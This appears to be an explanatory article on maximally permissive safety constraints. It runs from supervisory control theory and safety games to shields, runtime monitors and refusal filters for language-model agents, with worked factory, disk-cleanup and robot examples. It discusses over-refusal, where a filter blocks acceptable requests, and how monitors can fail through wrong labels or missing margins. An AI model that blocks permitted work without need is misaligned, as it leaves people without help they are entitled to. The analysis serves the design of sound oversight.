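# Maximal permissiveness: constraining AI systems as little as safety allows

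## What it means to constrain a system as little as safety allows

A constraint on an AI system is any rule or device that limits which actions the system may take. The term covers both a lock on a factory machine and a model's trained tendency to refuse. A constraint is maximally permissive when it forbids only what safety requires it to forbid. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling machines and processes, where it has an exact meaning. For some kinds of problem, a computer can find the maximally permissive constraint and prove that loosening it would be unsafe. AI developers pursue something similar with much less exact methods. A company that trains a chat model to decline dangerous requests still wants it to answer harmless ones, and someone who lets a software agent run commands on a server wants to block destructive commands without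 blocking useful ones.

### States, actions and policies

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. An *action* is something the system can do in a given state, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. A thermostat and a chess-playing neural network both have policies. Much of the theory assumes a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

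In its simplest form, a constraint maps each state to the set of actions permitted there. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses this form for software agents that run on language models. If which actions should be permitted depends on the past, the constraint has to map whole histories instead, or the state has to record the relevant part of the past. A policy complies with a constraint if it only ever picks permitted actions. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) calls such a map *sound* when every policy that complies with it, even an incompetent or hostile one, meets the requirement whatever the environment does.

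In a toy example, an agent has to free disk space on a server, and it can read a folder, back it up, delete it or halt. The agent must never delete the only copy, so safety depends only on whether a backup exists. This gives two states and eight pairs of state and action. If we assume that backups always work, all four constraints below are sound.

| Constraint | Permitted without a backup | Permitted with a backup | Pairs permitted, of 8 |
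|---|---|---|---|
| Halt always | halt | halt | 2 |
| Never delete | read, back up, halt | read, back up, halt | 6 |
| No reading after backup | read, back up, halt | back up, delete, halt | 6 |
| Delete only with a backup | read, back up, halt | read, back up, delete, halt | 7 |

"Halt always" prevents the system from losing any file, but also from freeing any space. Baheri and Wei call the equivalent constraint in their setting "safe and useless", though they use it to show that a sound constraint always exists. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, face the same problem with supervisors, which are constraints that can disable some events but cannot force any. A supervisor that refuses every proposal is safe, but the task may never end, so they also require that some permitted sequence of steps leads to a finish from every point a run can reach.

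It is therefore easy to make a constraint sound, but harder to make it both sound and *permissive*, meaning that it leaves much behaviour allowed. A sound constraint is *maximally permissive* if it allows every behaviour that any sound constraint allows. In the table, that constraint is "delete only with a backup", which forbids only the one pair that no sound constraint can permit.

Engineers who test a constraint usually call an acceptable action that it blocks a *false positive* and a harmful action that it allows a *false negative*. A sound constraint has no false negatives as long as its assumptions hold. The constraint "never delete" produces a false positive every time the agent tries to remove a folder that has a backup.

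### Two ways to compare constraints

One constraint is more permissive than another, in the strict sense, if it allows everything the other allows and more. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) applies this comparison by set inclusion to shields, which check each action an agent proposes against a model of its environment and block or replace the unsafe ones. The paper ranks shields by the set of policies each leaves unchanged.

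Comparing constraints by inclusion requires no weights and no judgement about which freedoms matter, but it often cannot rank two constraints. "Never delete" allows reading after a backup, "no reading after backup" allows deleting after a backup, and neither contains the other. This is harmless in the toy case, because a designer can merge the two into the fourth row, which is still sound. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) gives the general result that when the requirement is that something bad never happens, a unique maximally permissive strategy exists. Merging can fail under other requirements. If the rules tolerate a small probability of harm, two constraints can each use the whole allowance on a different risk, and their union then exceeds it. Heck and colleagues prove that in such cases there may be no single best constraint, only several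 that cannot be loosened without becoming unsound.

The alternative is to compare constraints by a numerical score. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) use one in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* because inclusion may not identify a most permissive constraint. They assign a penalty to each move and score a constraint by the average penalty per step of the moves it blocks. The simplest score in Dräger and colleagues' work is the sum of ψ(s, a) over every state s and every action a that the constraint forbids in s, where ψ(s, a) is the penalty for forbidding a in s.

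We can use a score to compare any two sets of restrictions, but somebody has to choose the penalties ψ. If blocking any action has a penalty of 1, the two middle rows of the table tie at 2. If blocking deletion after a backup has a penalty of 5, because freeing space is the whole job, "never delete" scores 6 and "no reading after backup" still scores 2. An auditor who needs to inspect folders would give blocked reading the higher penalty and get the opposite ranking. Dräger and colleagues say the totals need not mean anything by themselves and serve only for comparison. Equal weights are not neutral either. Baheri and Wei point out that the way to make a starting point safe with the fewest forbidden actions is to block every exit from it, which leaves the agent nowhere to go. They instead weight each action by how often a policy that pursues the task uses it.

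Unlike a fixed sum of penalties, which only loses terms when more is allowed, a score that accumulates while the system runs can contradict inclusion by favoring a stricter supervisor over one that allows everything it does and more. Gu and Zhu give an example with a start, a room and a goal. From the start, an agent can go straight to the goal or enter the room, where it can either leave for the goal or do something harmful. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent in, because the room itself is safe, and refuses only the harmful action. A stricter supervisor refuses entry. The score here is the number of refusals, assuming that after each one the agent proposes again with the same probabilities as before. If the agent tries to enter half the time, and once inside proposes the harmful action nine times in ten, their formulas give 4.5 expected refusals under the maximally permissive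 supervisor and 1 under the stricter one. Real language models may well change their proposals after a refusal, so the exact figures depend on this simplification. Even so, the example suggests that the supervisor that allows the most may not be the one that interferes least.

### Fixing the requirement first, or trading

There are also two different aims that people describe as "as safe as necessary, as free as possible". One is to fix the safety requirement first and then maximise freedom:

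maximise freedom(C) subject to risk(C) ≤ ε

Here C ranges over constraints and ε is a risk budget, possibly zero. Baheri and Wei set up their problem in this way. So do Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who maximise an agent's reward while holding the probability of a violation below a threshold. The other aim puts both quantities on one scale:

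maximise usefulness(C) − λ · harm(C)

The number λ sets how much work counts as equal to one unit of harm. Suppose that without the backup rule, the agent clears ten folders an hour instead of nine but destroys the only copy of something once every hundred hours. If λ is below 100 folders per lost copy, the second formula favors dropping the rule. The first formula with ε = 0 requires the rule no matter how much faster the agent would be without it.

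The two problems are closely related. A constraint that is optimal at a given λ also solves the first problem when the budget equals the harm it causes, because any constraint with no more harm and more usefulness would have scored better at that λ too. But the designer learns this budget only after choosing λ and finding the constraint. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make a related criticism of Lagrangian methods, which add an adjustable penalty for safety violations to a learning agent's reward. They say these methods often work well in practice but cannot guarantee safety at any particular time. Permissiveness can itself be one of the quantities traded off, as in *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023), which looks for a compromise between a low worst-case cost and a wide choice of moves.

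For irreversible harm, fixing the requirement first seems the better aim. The designer still has to make a value judgement, because setting any ε above zero means deciding, once and in advance, how much harm to accept for the sake of the work.

### What the first aim needs

Maximising freedom under a fixed safety requirement takes a model of the environment, because an action can be harmless in itself and still make later harm unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a car heading for a cliff. Braking at the edge is too late, so the constraint has to slow the car long before, and working out how long before requires a model of how the car moves. Without one, a cautious designer can only slow the car everywhere. The model can be coarse, provided it errs towards predicting too much danger. If data leave the probabilities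 uncertain, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each one with a set of plausible values and require safety under the worst of them. More data shrink the sets and restore some of the freedom.

Constraining a system as little as safety allows requires a written definition of harm. Alshiekh and colleagues write theirs in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as the rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. Nobody has a comparable formula for a harmful paragraph. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a toxicity classifier's score instead, and they prove their guarantee for an idealised mathematical model of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They state explicitly that the result applies to that model and that score, not to the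 behaviour of a deployed language model.

Without a model or a definition, developers can pursue the goal only by measuring two error rates. People label a sample of requests as acceptable or harmful, and developers count how many acceptable requests their system blocks and how many harmful ones it lets through. (For chat models, refusing an acceptable request is called over-refusal.) Developers can then show that one system blocks fewer acceptable requests than another without missing more harmful ones, but not that blocking any particular acceptable request was unavoidable or that an even looser system would have been unsafe. The rates also hold only for the mix of requests in the sample. If one request in ten thousand is harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable requests blocks about a hundred of them for each harmful one it could catch.

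### Why want it, and what could go wrong

A permissive constraint lets the system get more done, and it can also remain useful when the policy changes. Heck and colleagues define shields so that they do not depend on the policy at all. Baheri and Wei point out that operators replace the language model inside an agent every few months, and that a certificate covering every compliant policy still holds after the replacement. A constraint fitted too tightly to one model's behavior may block good actions by the next. Spare options are useful within a single run too, since an action can unexpectedly become unavailable, as Dräger and colleagues note. A constraint that keeps interrupting legitimate work also gives people a reason to switch it off or work around it.

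The main worry about a maximally permissive constraint is that it leaves no margin for error in the model, because it allows everything the model classifies as safe. The least restrictive filter in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) leaves a machine's ordinary controller alone until the system reaches the computed boundary, and only then takes over. If the boundary is slightly off, the filter takes over too late. The disk-cleaning agent has the same weakness. If one backup in a thousand fails silently, the rule "delete only with a backup" will eventually let the agent delete an only copy, while the cruder rule "never delete" will not.

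A designer can build a safety margin into the requirement and still minimise interference. Singh and colleagues' filter keeps the toxicity score a set distance from the threshold and, within that stricter rule, alters the proposed control as little as possible. But a margin protects only against errors in the quantity it applies to. Gu and Zhu list ways their own guarantee can fail. In one, which no margin would prevent, the software that labels an agent's requests mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the test copy.

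### From control theory to language models

The exact version of the goal dates from the 1980s, when Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham worked out how to compute a supervisor that restricts a plant, such as a factory line, no more than its specification demands. Computer scientists, including Bouyer and colleagues, later studied the question as a game between a controller and its environment, and Dräger and colleagues added chance to the game. Alshiekh and colleagues then put shields around agents that learn by trial and error. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed applying control theory's safety filters to conversation. In its example, the filter changes an assistant's answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) developed this into a design for guardrails on generative AI, in which a monitor checks each candidate action and a fallback policy replaces the unsafe ones.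 Gu and Zhu's harness for language-model agents uses Ramadge and Wonham's method directly. Refusal training and misuse classifiers, the constraints that most users of chat models encounter, have a similar aim but no formal guarantee.

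## A factory supervisor that forbids no more than it must

Ramadge and Wonham developed their method, supervisory control, in the early 1980s. It deals with systems that jump from one state to another when something happens, such as a part arriving at a machine or a network losing a packet. Engineers at the time mostly simulated such systems, wrote the control logic by hand and corrected it as faults turned up. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall that computer specialists thought the new theory trivial, control specialists thought it impractical, and one referee wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to receive the main paper accepted it.

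Permissiveness was part of the theory from the beginning. Ramadge and Wonham asked for the supervisor that leaves the plant the widest range of behaviour its specification allows, to rule out trivial solutions such as disabling everything.

### Events a supervisor can and cannot block

The theory models the plant as an automaton. An automaton has a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a set of events that take it from one state to another. A *history* is a sequence of events the plant can produce from its starting state, and L is the set of all histories. The literature calls L a language because histories are strings of symbols. The model includes the order of events but not the time between them.

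In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham divide events into controllable ones, such as the start of a job, which the supervisor can disable at any time, and uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, which it cannot disable. After each sequence of events, the supervisor chooses which controllable events to disable, and the plant then produces any one of the events that remain. The supervisor cannot force an event to happen, so it cannot start a machine itself.

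A designer describes the acceptable behaviour as a set K of histories. If a history is acceptable, then so is every earlier stage of it, so K contains all the beginnings of its members. K is *controllable* if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

Here Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, and KΣᵤ is the set of histories formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a history in K. Intersecting with L keeps only the extensions that the plant can produce. So K is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn an acceptable history into an unacceptable one.

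Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can restrict the plant to exactly the histories in a nonempty K if and only if K is controllable. If K is controllable, the supervisor disables each controllable event that would lead out of K. Otherwise, after some acceptable history, the plant can leave K through an event that no supervisor can stop.

### Two machines and a buffer

Villa and Zavatteri, in *Class Notes on Supervisory Control*, work through a small factory from Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). Machine 1 takes workpieces from an endless supply, works on each one, and puts it into a buffer that holds one piece. Machine 2 takes the piece out of the buffer and completes it. The supervisor can prevent either machine from starting but not from finishing. Ramadge and Wonham's machines can also break down. Without breakdowns, each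 machine is either idle or working and the buffer is either empty or full, which gives eight states. Machine 1 must never deliver a piece to a full buffer.

This requirement is not controllable. Suppose machine 1 starts, finishes and starts again. The buffer now holds one piece and machine 1 is working on another. If machine 1 finishes before machine 2 empties the buffer, the buffer will overflow. The supervisor can neither force machine 2 to start nor stop machine 1 from finishing. The two states in which machine 1 is working and the buffer is full are therefore unsafe, and the last event the supervisor could have blocked was machine 1's second start.

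So the maximally permissive supervisor disables machine 1's start exactly when the buffer is full, and this leaves six states. (It also disables machine 2's start when the buffer is empty, which the lack of a piece would prevent anyway.)

Now suppose a cautious engineer lets machine 1 start only when the buffer is empty and machine 2 is idle as well. This supervisor is also sound. The table compares the two supervisors.

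| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Buffer | Maximally permissive supervisor | Cautious supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | empty | allows the state | allows the state |
| working | idle | empty | allows the state | allows the state |
| idle | idle | full | allows the state, blocks start 1 | allows the state, blocks start 1 |
| idle | working | empty | allows the state | allows the state, blocks start 1 |
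| working | working | empty | allows the state | prevents the state |
| idle | working | full | allows the state, blocks start 1 | prevents the state |
| working | idle | full | prevents the state | prevents the state |
| working | working | full | prevents the state | prevents the state |

Under the cautious supervisor, the factory cycles through four states in a fixed order, and the two machines never work at the same time. If every job takes a minute and handling takes no time, the factory completes a piece every two minutes. The maximally permissive supervisor allows one every minute. The cautious supervisor's extra rule halves the output and adds no safety, because the permissive supervisor already prevents the buffer from overflowing.

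The rule stays the same if the machines can break down. Each machine then has three conditions, so there are 18 states. Three of them are unsafe, because machine 1 is working while the buffer is full. Once the supervisor prevents those, the plant can no longer reach the three states in which machine 1 is down and the buffer is full, so 12 states remain.

Whether a supervisor is maximally permissive depends on the model, though. If machine 1 needed an hour for each piece and machine 2 always emptied the buffer within a minute, it would be safe to start machine 1 while the buffer was full. A model that records only the order of events leaves out these times, so a supervisor based on it has to forbid starting machine 1 then.

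Maximal permissiveness is also relative to the specification. In one version of the exercise, Villa and Zavatteri add the requirement that machine 1 must not start while machine 2 is broken. This rule is not needed to keep the buffer from overflowing, since machine 1 could safely fill an empty buffer during the repair, though there may be other good reasons for it. The resulting supervisor still enforces the rule. The method removes restrictions that the specification does not need, but it cannot detect when the specification is stricter than its purpose requires.

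### Why there is a single best supervisor

When K is not controllable, the designer has to settle for a controllable part of it. There may be many such parts. The central theorem of supervisory control is that one of them contains all the others, because any union of controllable behaviours is also controllable.

Cai (2024) gives the short proof in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Hands-On Python Software Tool*. Let T₁ and T₂ be two controllable parts of K. Take any history in their union, and suppose that the plant can then produce an uncontrollable event. The history belongs to T₁ or to T₂, say T₁. Since T₁ is controllable, the history extended by that event is also in T₁, and therefore in the union. The same argument works for any number of parts, so the union of all the controllable parts of K is controllable too. This union contains all of them, so it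 is the largest, and a supervisor that enforces it is maximally permissive.

Cai's example is a printer that must not break down more than once. A supervisor can block print jobs, repairs and the sale of the printer, but not breakdowns. One sound supervisor forbids repair after the first breakdown, so the owner can only sell the printer. Another forbids the sale and allows repair, but blocks any print job after the repair. Merging the two gives a supervisor that allows both repair and sale and blocks only print jobs after a repair. The merged supervisor is still sound, because it allows only what at least one of the two already allowed.

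Ramadge and Wonham warn that control problems do not always have a best solution of this kind. There may be none once the model includes communication delays or simultaneous events. When one does exist, the search is easier because the designer can look for a single solution instead of comparing rival ones.

### Finding the best supervisor by repeated removal

Wonham and Ramadge (1984), in *On the supremal controllable sublanguage of a given language*, showed how to compute the largest controllable part of K. Start with K itself and shrink it in rounds:

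K₀ = K

Kᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ K : tΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ Kᵢ for every beginning t of s }

A history s survives a round if, at every stage t of s, each uncontrollable event the plant could produce next leads to a history still in the current set. The computation ends when a round leaves the set unchanged. Such a set is called a *fixed point*, and this one is the largest. If the plant and specification have finitely many states, the computation always ends after finitely many rounds.

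Software works on states, since the histories are usually infinite in number. Cai's version has these steps:

1. Combine the plant and the requirement into one automaton, whose states record the condition of both.
2. Find every state in which the plant can produce an uncontrollable event that the automaton no longer permits, and remove it.
3. Remove every state that the plant can no longer reach, or from which it can no longer complete a task.
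4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.
5. In each remaining state, disable the controllable events that lead to removed states or break the requirement.

In the small factory, the first round removes the two unsafe states. The plant can enter them from the other six only when machine 1 starts, which is controllable, so the second round removes nothing. If machine 1 instead restarts by itself, its start is uncontrollable, and the second round also removes the two states with machine 1 idle and the buffer full, since machine 1 could start from there. Machine 2 can then never receive a piece, so the two remaining states in which it is working become unreachable and are removed too. Of the last two states, the one with machine 1 working is removed because machine 1 finishing would lead to a removed state, and the initial state is removed because machine 1 could start from there.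 No states remain, which proves that no supervisor can protect the buffer.

Step 3 can also cause further removals. Cai describes a warehouse robot that must stay out of the area where people work. Traffic lights can stop the robot at some junctions but not at others, and no light can stop it from moving from one shelf area into the human area. The algorithm therefore removes that shelf area. The robot can then no longer complete its delivery from the location before it, so the algorithm removes that location too. It also removes the location before that, because no light can stop the robot from moving from there into the dead end. The final supervisor prevents the robot from starting on that route, several moves before it would reach any danger.

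The repetition is easy to get wrong. In *On the Supremal L-Controllable Sublanguage of a Non Prefix-Closed Language* (1994), Ziller and Cury proposed an algorithm that avoids a separate check for dead ends. A note appended to the paper reports that discussions with a group at the University of Toronto showed the algorithm could leave some dead ends in place. The remedy was to check for dead ends at the end and, if any remain, go back to the removal step.

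No state goes unless it has to. The algorithm removes a state only if the plant cannot reach it, if it has no way to complete a task, or if an uncontrollable event can take the plant from it to somewhere forbidden or already removed. Any supervisor that meets the requirement and keeps completion possible would have to avoid the same states. (Keeping completion possible does not guarantee that the plant ever completes anything, which is a stronger demand.)

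Computing the most permissive supervisor makes it possible to tell a necessary restriction from an overcautious one. Ramadge and Wonham put a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms connected by one-way doors, and the supervisor can close all but one of the doors. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The computed supervisor lets either animal leave its starting room, but as soon as one has left, it shuts the other in. This rule gives the animals as much freedom as the two requirements permit, even though it looks overcautious.

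### What the computation costs

If the plant has m states and the specification has n, the procedure needs at most mn rounds, and Ramadge and Wonham put the total time on the order of m²n². That is modest for a given number of states, but the number of states multiplies with every added component. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, a workcell with ten machines of five states each has 5¹⁰ states, or about ten million.

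A designer can instead give each requirement its own small supervisor and run them all side by side. An event can then occur only if no supervisor disables it. Ramadge and Wonham try this on a larger factory, where two machines feed a buffer, a third empties it, and rules determine which machine to repair first. A single supervisor for all the requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions. A handful of small supervisors, some of which only count pieces or free slots, have exactly the same effect together, so the simplification does not reduce permissiveness.

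This does not always work. Two supervisors can each leave the plant a way to complete its tasks but together leave it none, for instance because each blocks the route the other leaves open. Wonham and colleagues note that ruling this out for a whole plant again takes exponential effort in general.

### When the supervisor cannot see every event

So far the supervisor has seen everything the plant does. If some events are invisible to it, different histories can look the same, and it has to make the same decision after each. A behaviour K is *observable* if, whenever two histories in K look alike to the supervisor, no event is acceptable after one and unacceptable after the other. A supervisor that cannot see every event can restrict the plant to exactly K if and only if K is both controllable and observable.

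The union of two observable behaviours is not always observable. For example, a press with a safety hatch must not run once the hatch has been opened. The supervisor can lock the hatch and block the press, but it has no sensor to show whether anyone has opened the hatch. One safe supervisor keeps the hatch locked until the press has run. Another leaves the hatch unlocked and never lets the press run. Merging them would leave the hatch unlocked and the press free to run, so the press could run after someone opened the hatch. Each supervisor allows something the other forbids, and both are maximally permissive, so the mathematics gives no basis for choosing between them. If the hatch had a sensor, a single supervisor could leave both the hatch and the press free at first and block the press only after someone opened the hatch.

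Wonham and colleagues think that settling for any supervisor that cannot be loosened further is little help in practice, because the designer generally has no idea where to look for one. Even if the designer has found a suitable observable behaviour, no algorithm can build the supervisor for it in polynomial time, assuming, as is usual, that P ≠ NP.

Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that are stricter than observability but survive union. The oldest is *normality*. Let P be the operation that erases the invisible events from a history. K is normal if

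K = L ∩ P⁻¹(P(K))

The right-hand side contains every history of the plant that looks like some history in K. So K is normal if the visible events alone are enough to tell whether a plant history belongs to it. The union of normal behaviours is also normal, so K has a largest part that is both controllable and normal. Computing this part is often feasible, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

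Requiring normality reduces permissiveness, because a supervisor that enforces a normal behaviour can only disable events it can observe. If the rule in the press example were that nobody may open the hatch at all, the obvious supervisor would lock the hatch and let the press run. But a history in which someone opens the hatch looks the same to the supervisor as one in which nobody has, so a normal behaviour must contain both or neither. The first history breaks the rule, so the behaviour must exclude both, and nothing remains. Wonham and colleagues note that the normal solution can be empty even when a good observable one exists.

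Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, proposed a condition that lies between observability and normality. Ordinary observability compares only histories within K, so merging two behaviours can create conflicts between look-alikes that had been in separate behaviours. *Relative observability* uses a reference set of histories, fixed in advance, and requires every decision to be right for all the look-alikes in that set, whether or not K contains them. Because merging does not change the reference set, it creates no new conflicts, and a largest solution exists. The supervisor can also disable events it cannot see. If the rule is that nobody may open the hatch, and the reference set is the permitted histories, the solution is to lock the hatch and let the press run.

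The result is generally larger than the normal one, but it is the best only among relatively observable behaviours. Under the original rule, where people may open the hatch as long as the press does not run afterwards, both conditions lead to the supervisor that never lets the press run. They exclude the other supervisor, which is equally sound and probably more useful to the press's owner. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages*, later showed how to compute the largest relatively observable behaviour with the same kind of shrinking iteration that Ramadge and Wonham had used.

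### Deadlock and the price of an exact answer

Even when a best supervisor exists, finding it can take a great deal of computation. The standard example is deadlock. One job holds a drill and waits for a lathe, while another holds the lathe and waits for the drill, so neither can continue. In *A practical approach for maximally permissive liveness-enforcing supervision*, Nazeem and Reveliotis study systems in which many jobs compete for limited resources. They call a state safe if there is some order in which all the current jobs can finish. The maximally permissive supervisor allows a step exactly when the next state is safe.

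For most classes of such systems, computing this supervisor is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the system's description unless P = NP. This is consistent with Ramadge and Wonham's bound, which is polynomial in the number of states, because a short list of resources and job types can describe a system with an enormous number of states. Much of the earlier work used tests that were quick to compute but also blocked some safe steps.

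Nazeem and Reveliotis keep the exact supervisor but do the slow part, finding all the safe and unsafe states, once, before the system runs. While the system is running, the supervisor only has to check whether the next step leads into an unsafe state, which doesn't require the full list. They describe a state by the number of jobs at each stage of processing. If a state is unsafe, adding more jobs to it cannot make it safe. The supervisor therefore needs to store only the *minimal* unsafe states among those that a single step from a safe state can reach. It blocks a step if the next state has at least as many jobs at every stage as one of the stored states.

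One of their test systems has seven types of resource, three units of each, and four types of job with 20 stages in total. It can reach 351,604 states, of which 216,190 are unsafe, but the supervisor needs to store only 49. Six of the 20 job counts are zero in all 49, so the supervisor can ignore those counts, and a tree-like structure stores the rest in 399 integers. This doesn't make the supervisor any less permissive, because the short list gives the same answer as the full one in every state the system can reach under its control. The largest system with reported figures has about 4.2 million reachable states. Its supervisor needs to store 257 states, and the computation took 150 seconds on a single processor core. None of their tests took longer than ten minutes.

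The problem is still NP-hard, and for a large enough system even the advance computation will be infeasible. The method also assumes a central controller that sees every event and must authorise every step. Nazeem and Reveliotis acknowledge that uncontrollable events could undermine the shortcut. For example, if jobs can move to another stage by themselves, an additional job might block a harmful move by occupying a resource, so a state with more jobs could be safe when one with fewer is not.

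## Games in which the system must also reach a goal

Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors keep completion possible but do not guarantee it. In their small factory, machine 2 can leave a piece in the buffer forever, because the supervisor cannot make the machine start. Many systems need that guarantee, such as a delivery robot that must complete its deliveries or a server that must eventually answer each request. Computer scientists study such requirements as games between a system and its environment, and in many of these games no constraint is maximally permissive.

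### Playing against the environment

A *game graph* is a finite set of vertices joined by one-way edges. Each vertex stands for a state and belongs either to the system or to the environment, which is everything outside the system's control, such as people and faults. A token starts on one vertex, and the owner of the token's current vertex moves it along an edge to the next. This goes on forever, so a *play* is an infinite path through the graph. The requirement determines which plays the system wins. The theory assumes that the environment may make the worst possible move every time, even where a real environment would behave more or less at random.

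A *strategy* lists the moves the system may make after each history. It must allow at least one move but can allow several, so it is a constraint and not just a policy. A strategy is *winning* from a vertex if the system wins every play that starts there and follows the strategy. A winning strategy is therefore a sound constraint. The *winning region* is the set of vertices from which the system has a winning strategy.

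In a *safety game*, the system wins if the token never enters a forbidden vertex. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, find the winning region by repeatedly removing vertices, as in supervisory control, with the environment's moves in place of uncontrollable events. The environment can force the token from any removed vertex into a forbidden one, so no winning strategy can allow a move out of the winning region. The system can always stay inside this region, so the rule "never leave the winning region" is winning. This rule allows everything that any winning strategy allows, and it needs no memory because the allowed moves depend only on the current vertex.

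### A robot that may wait

Suppose a robot stands at a dock with a parcel. It can wait there or deliver the parcel. The only requirement is that it delivers the parcel eventually.

For every number n, the strategy "wait at most n times, then deliver" is winning. A strategy that allowed everything these strategies allow would permit another wait after any number of waits, so the robot could wait forever and the system would lose. There is therefore no most permissive winning strategy. Unlike the press with the unmonitored hatch, which had two maximally permissive supervisors, the robot has none, because every winning strategy limits waiting and a designer can always raise the limit by one.

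Merging controllable behaviours is safe in supervisory control because any violation happens at a definite step. A system that must reach a goal can also fail by waiting forever, and that failure doesn't happen at any particular step, because the system can wait for any finite time and still reach the goal.

Bernet and colleagues prove that, in general, a most permissive winning strategy exists only if every path inside the winning region wins, in which case the game amounts to a safety game. Suppose some infinite path stays inside the winning region but loses. For each finite beginning of that path, the system has a winning strategy that allows it to follow the path that far and then switches to a strategy that wins from there. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all these beginnings, so it would allow the whole losing path and would not be a winning strategy.

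One option is to set a deadline. "Deliver within ten steps" is a safety requirement, because a robot that breaks it does so at a definite step, and "never leave the winning region" is again the best strategy once the state includes a step count. This is probably the simplest solution if the designer can justify a particular deadline. But the deadline is stricter than the original requirement, and often no particular number is right.

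### Requirements about what happens forever

The standard way to write requirements of this kind is the *parity condition*. Each vertex has a number called its *priority*, and the system wins if the smallest priority that the play visits infinitely often is even. Some papers use the largest instead, but this makes no real difference. If the dock has priority 1 and the delivered state has priority 0, a robot that waits at the dock forever visits only priority 1 and loses. To require that the token visit some place only finitely often, a designer can give that place priority 1 and everywhere else priority 2. Parity conditions can express any requirement that a temporal-logic formula can, though sometimes only on a larger graph.

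If the system can win a parity game, it can win with a *memoryless* strategy, one whose allowed moves depend only on the current vertex. Bernet and colleagues use this fact to look for a single winning strategy that allows everything memoryless winning strategies allow, giving up on covering all winning strategies.

Even this can take memory. In one of their examples, retold here with a robot, the robot can go from a store to a workshop either directly or through an area where people work. From the workshop it can stay or return to the store. It may pass through the people's area only finitely often. One memoryless winning strategy never enters that area, and another never returns from the workshop. Merging the two would let the robot loop through the people's area forever. A strategy that covers both can allow the return only until the robot has passed through the area once. It could equally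 well allow the return until the robot has passed through five times, so again no particular limit is the natural choice.

### Counting towards a limit

Bernet and colleagues turn any parity game into a safety game by adding counters. There is one counter for each odd priority p, and its limit is the number of vertices with that priority. The counters change as the token moves:

1. When the token leaves a vertex with an odd priority, add one to that priority's counter and reset the counters for all larger priorities.
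2. If that counter is already at its limit, carry the one over to the next smaller odd priority, as in ordinary addition.
3. When the token leaves a vertex with an even priority, reset the counters for all larger priorities.
4. If there is no smaller counter with room, the counters overflow. Overflow is the only thing the new safety game forbids.

A play that never overflows must win. If the smallest priority it visited infinitely often were odd, that priority's counter would eventually stop being reset, and the counters would overflow. A memoryless winning strategy also never causes an overflow. To exceed a counter's limit, the play would have to visit some vertex of that odd priority twice without visiting a smaller priority in between. A memoryless strategy that allows such a loop once lets the play repeat it forever, so it isn't winning. The most permissive strategy in the safety game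 therefore covers every memoryless winning strategy in the original.

The resulting strategy is disappointing for the robot at the dock because it forbids waiting altogether. The dock is the only vertex with an odd priority, so its counter has a limit of 1. A single wait uses up the count, and the delivery afterwards would cause an overflow. The strategy still meets Bernet and colleagues' definition, since a memoryless strategy that allowed one wait would allow endless waiting. The construction also works with higher limits, and a limit of 10 would let the robot wait nine times. In effect, the designer is still setting a deadline, which restarts whenever the play visits a smaller even priority.

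Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012), in *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, point out that the counters admit not only the memoryless strategies but also strategies with memory that keep a similar score within the limits. They extend the method to Muller games, where winning depends on exactly which vertices the play visits infinitely often. A limit of two is enough for Muller games of any size.

The safety game can be exponentially larger than the original. However, a lower counter reading never hurts the system, so an algorithm only needs to store, for each vertex, the highest reading from which the system can still win. Finding the strategy this way takes no longer than the best method known in 2002 for the simpler task of finding the winning region.

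### Scoring what a strategy blocks

Bouyer and colleagues keep the full range of strategies and rank them by the average penalty per step for blocked moves. Suppose that the robot now gets a new parcel after each delivery and has to keep delivering forever, and that blocking a wait has a penalty of 1. If the robot may wait k times before each delivery, the worst round consists of k waits, a delivery and a return to the dock, with one blocked move. The average penalty is then

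1 / (k + 2)

The average is 0.5 if the robot may never wait, 0.1 if it may wait eight times and 0.01 if it may wait 98 times. No fixed limit brings the average to 0, but a strategy that raises the limit after every delivery does. Bouyer and colleagues use a similar game to show that the best strategy may need infinite memory. They also prove that some strategy always achieves the lowest possible average, so this score guarantees a best strategy, which set inclusion could not. When that strategy needs infinite memory, a real controller would have to settle for an average close to the lowest.

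The average is also unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. If the robot has just one parcel to deliver, any winning strategy needs to block only one move in the whole infinite play, so the average is 0 whether the strategy forbids waiting altogether or allows a million waits. For tasks that end, a total penalty would probably be more informative.

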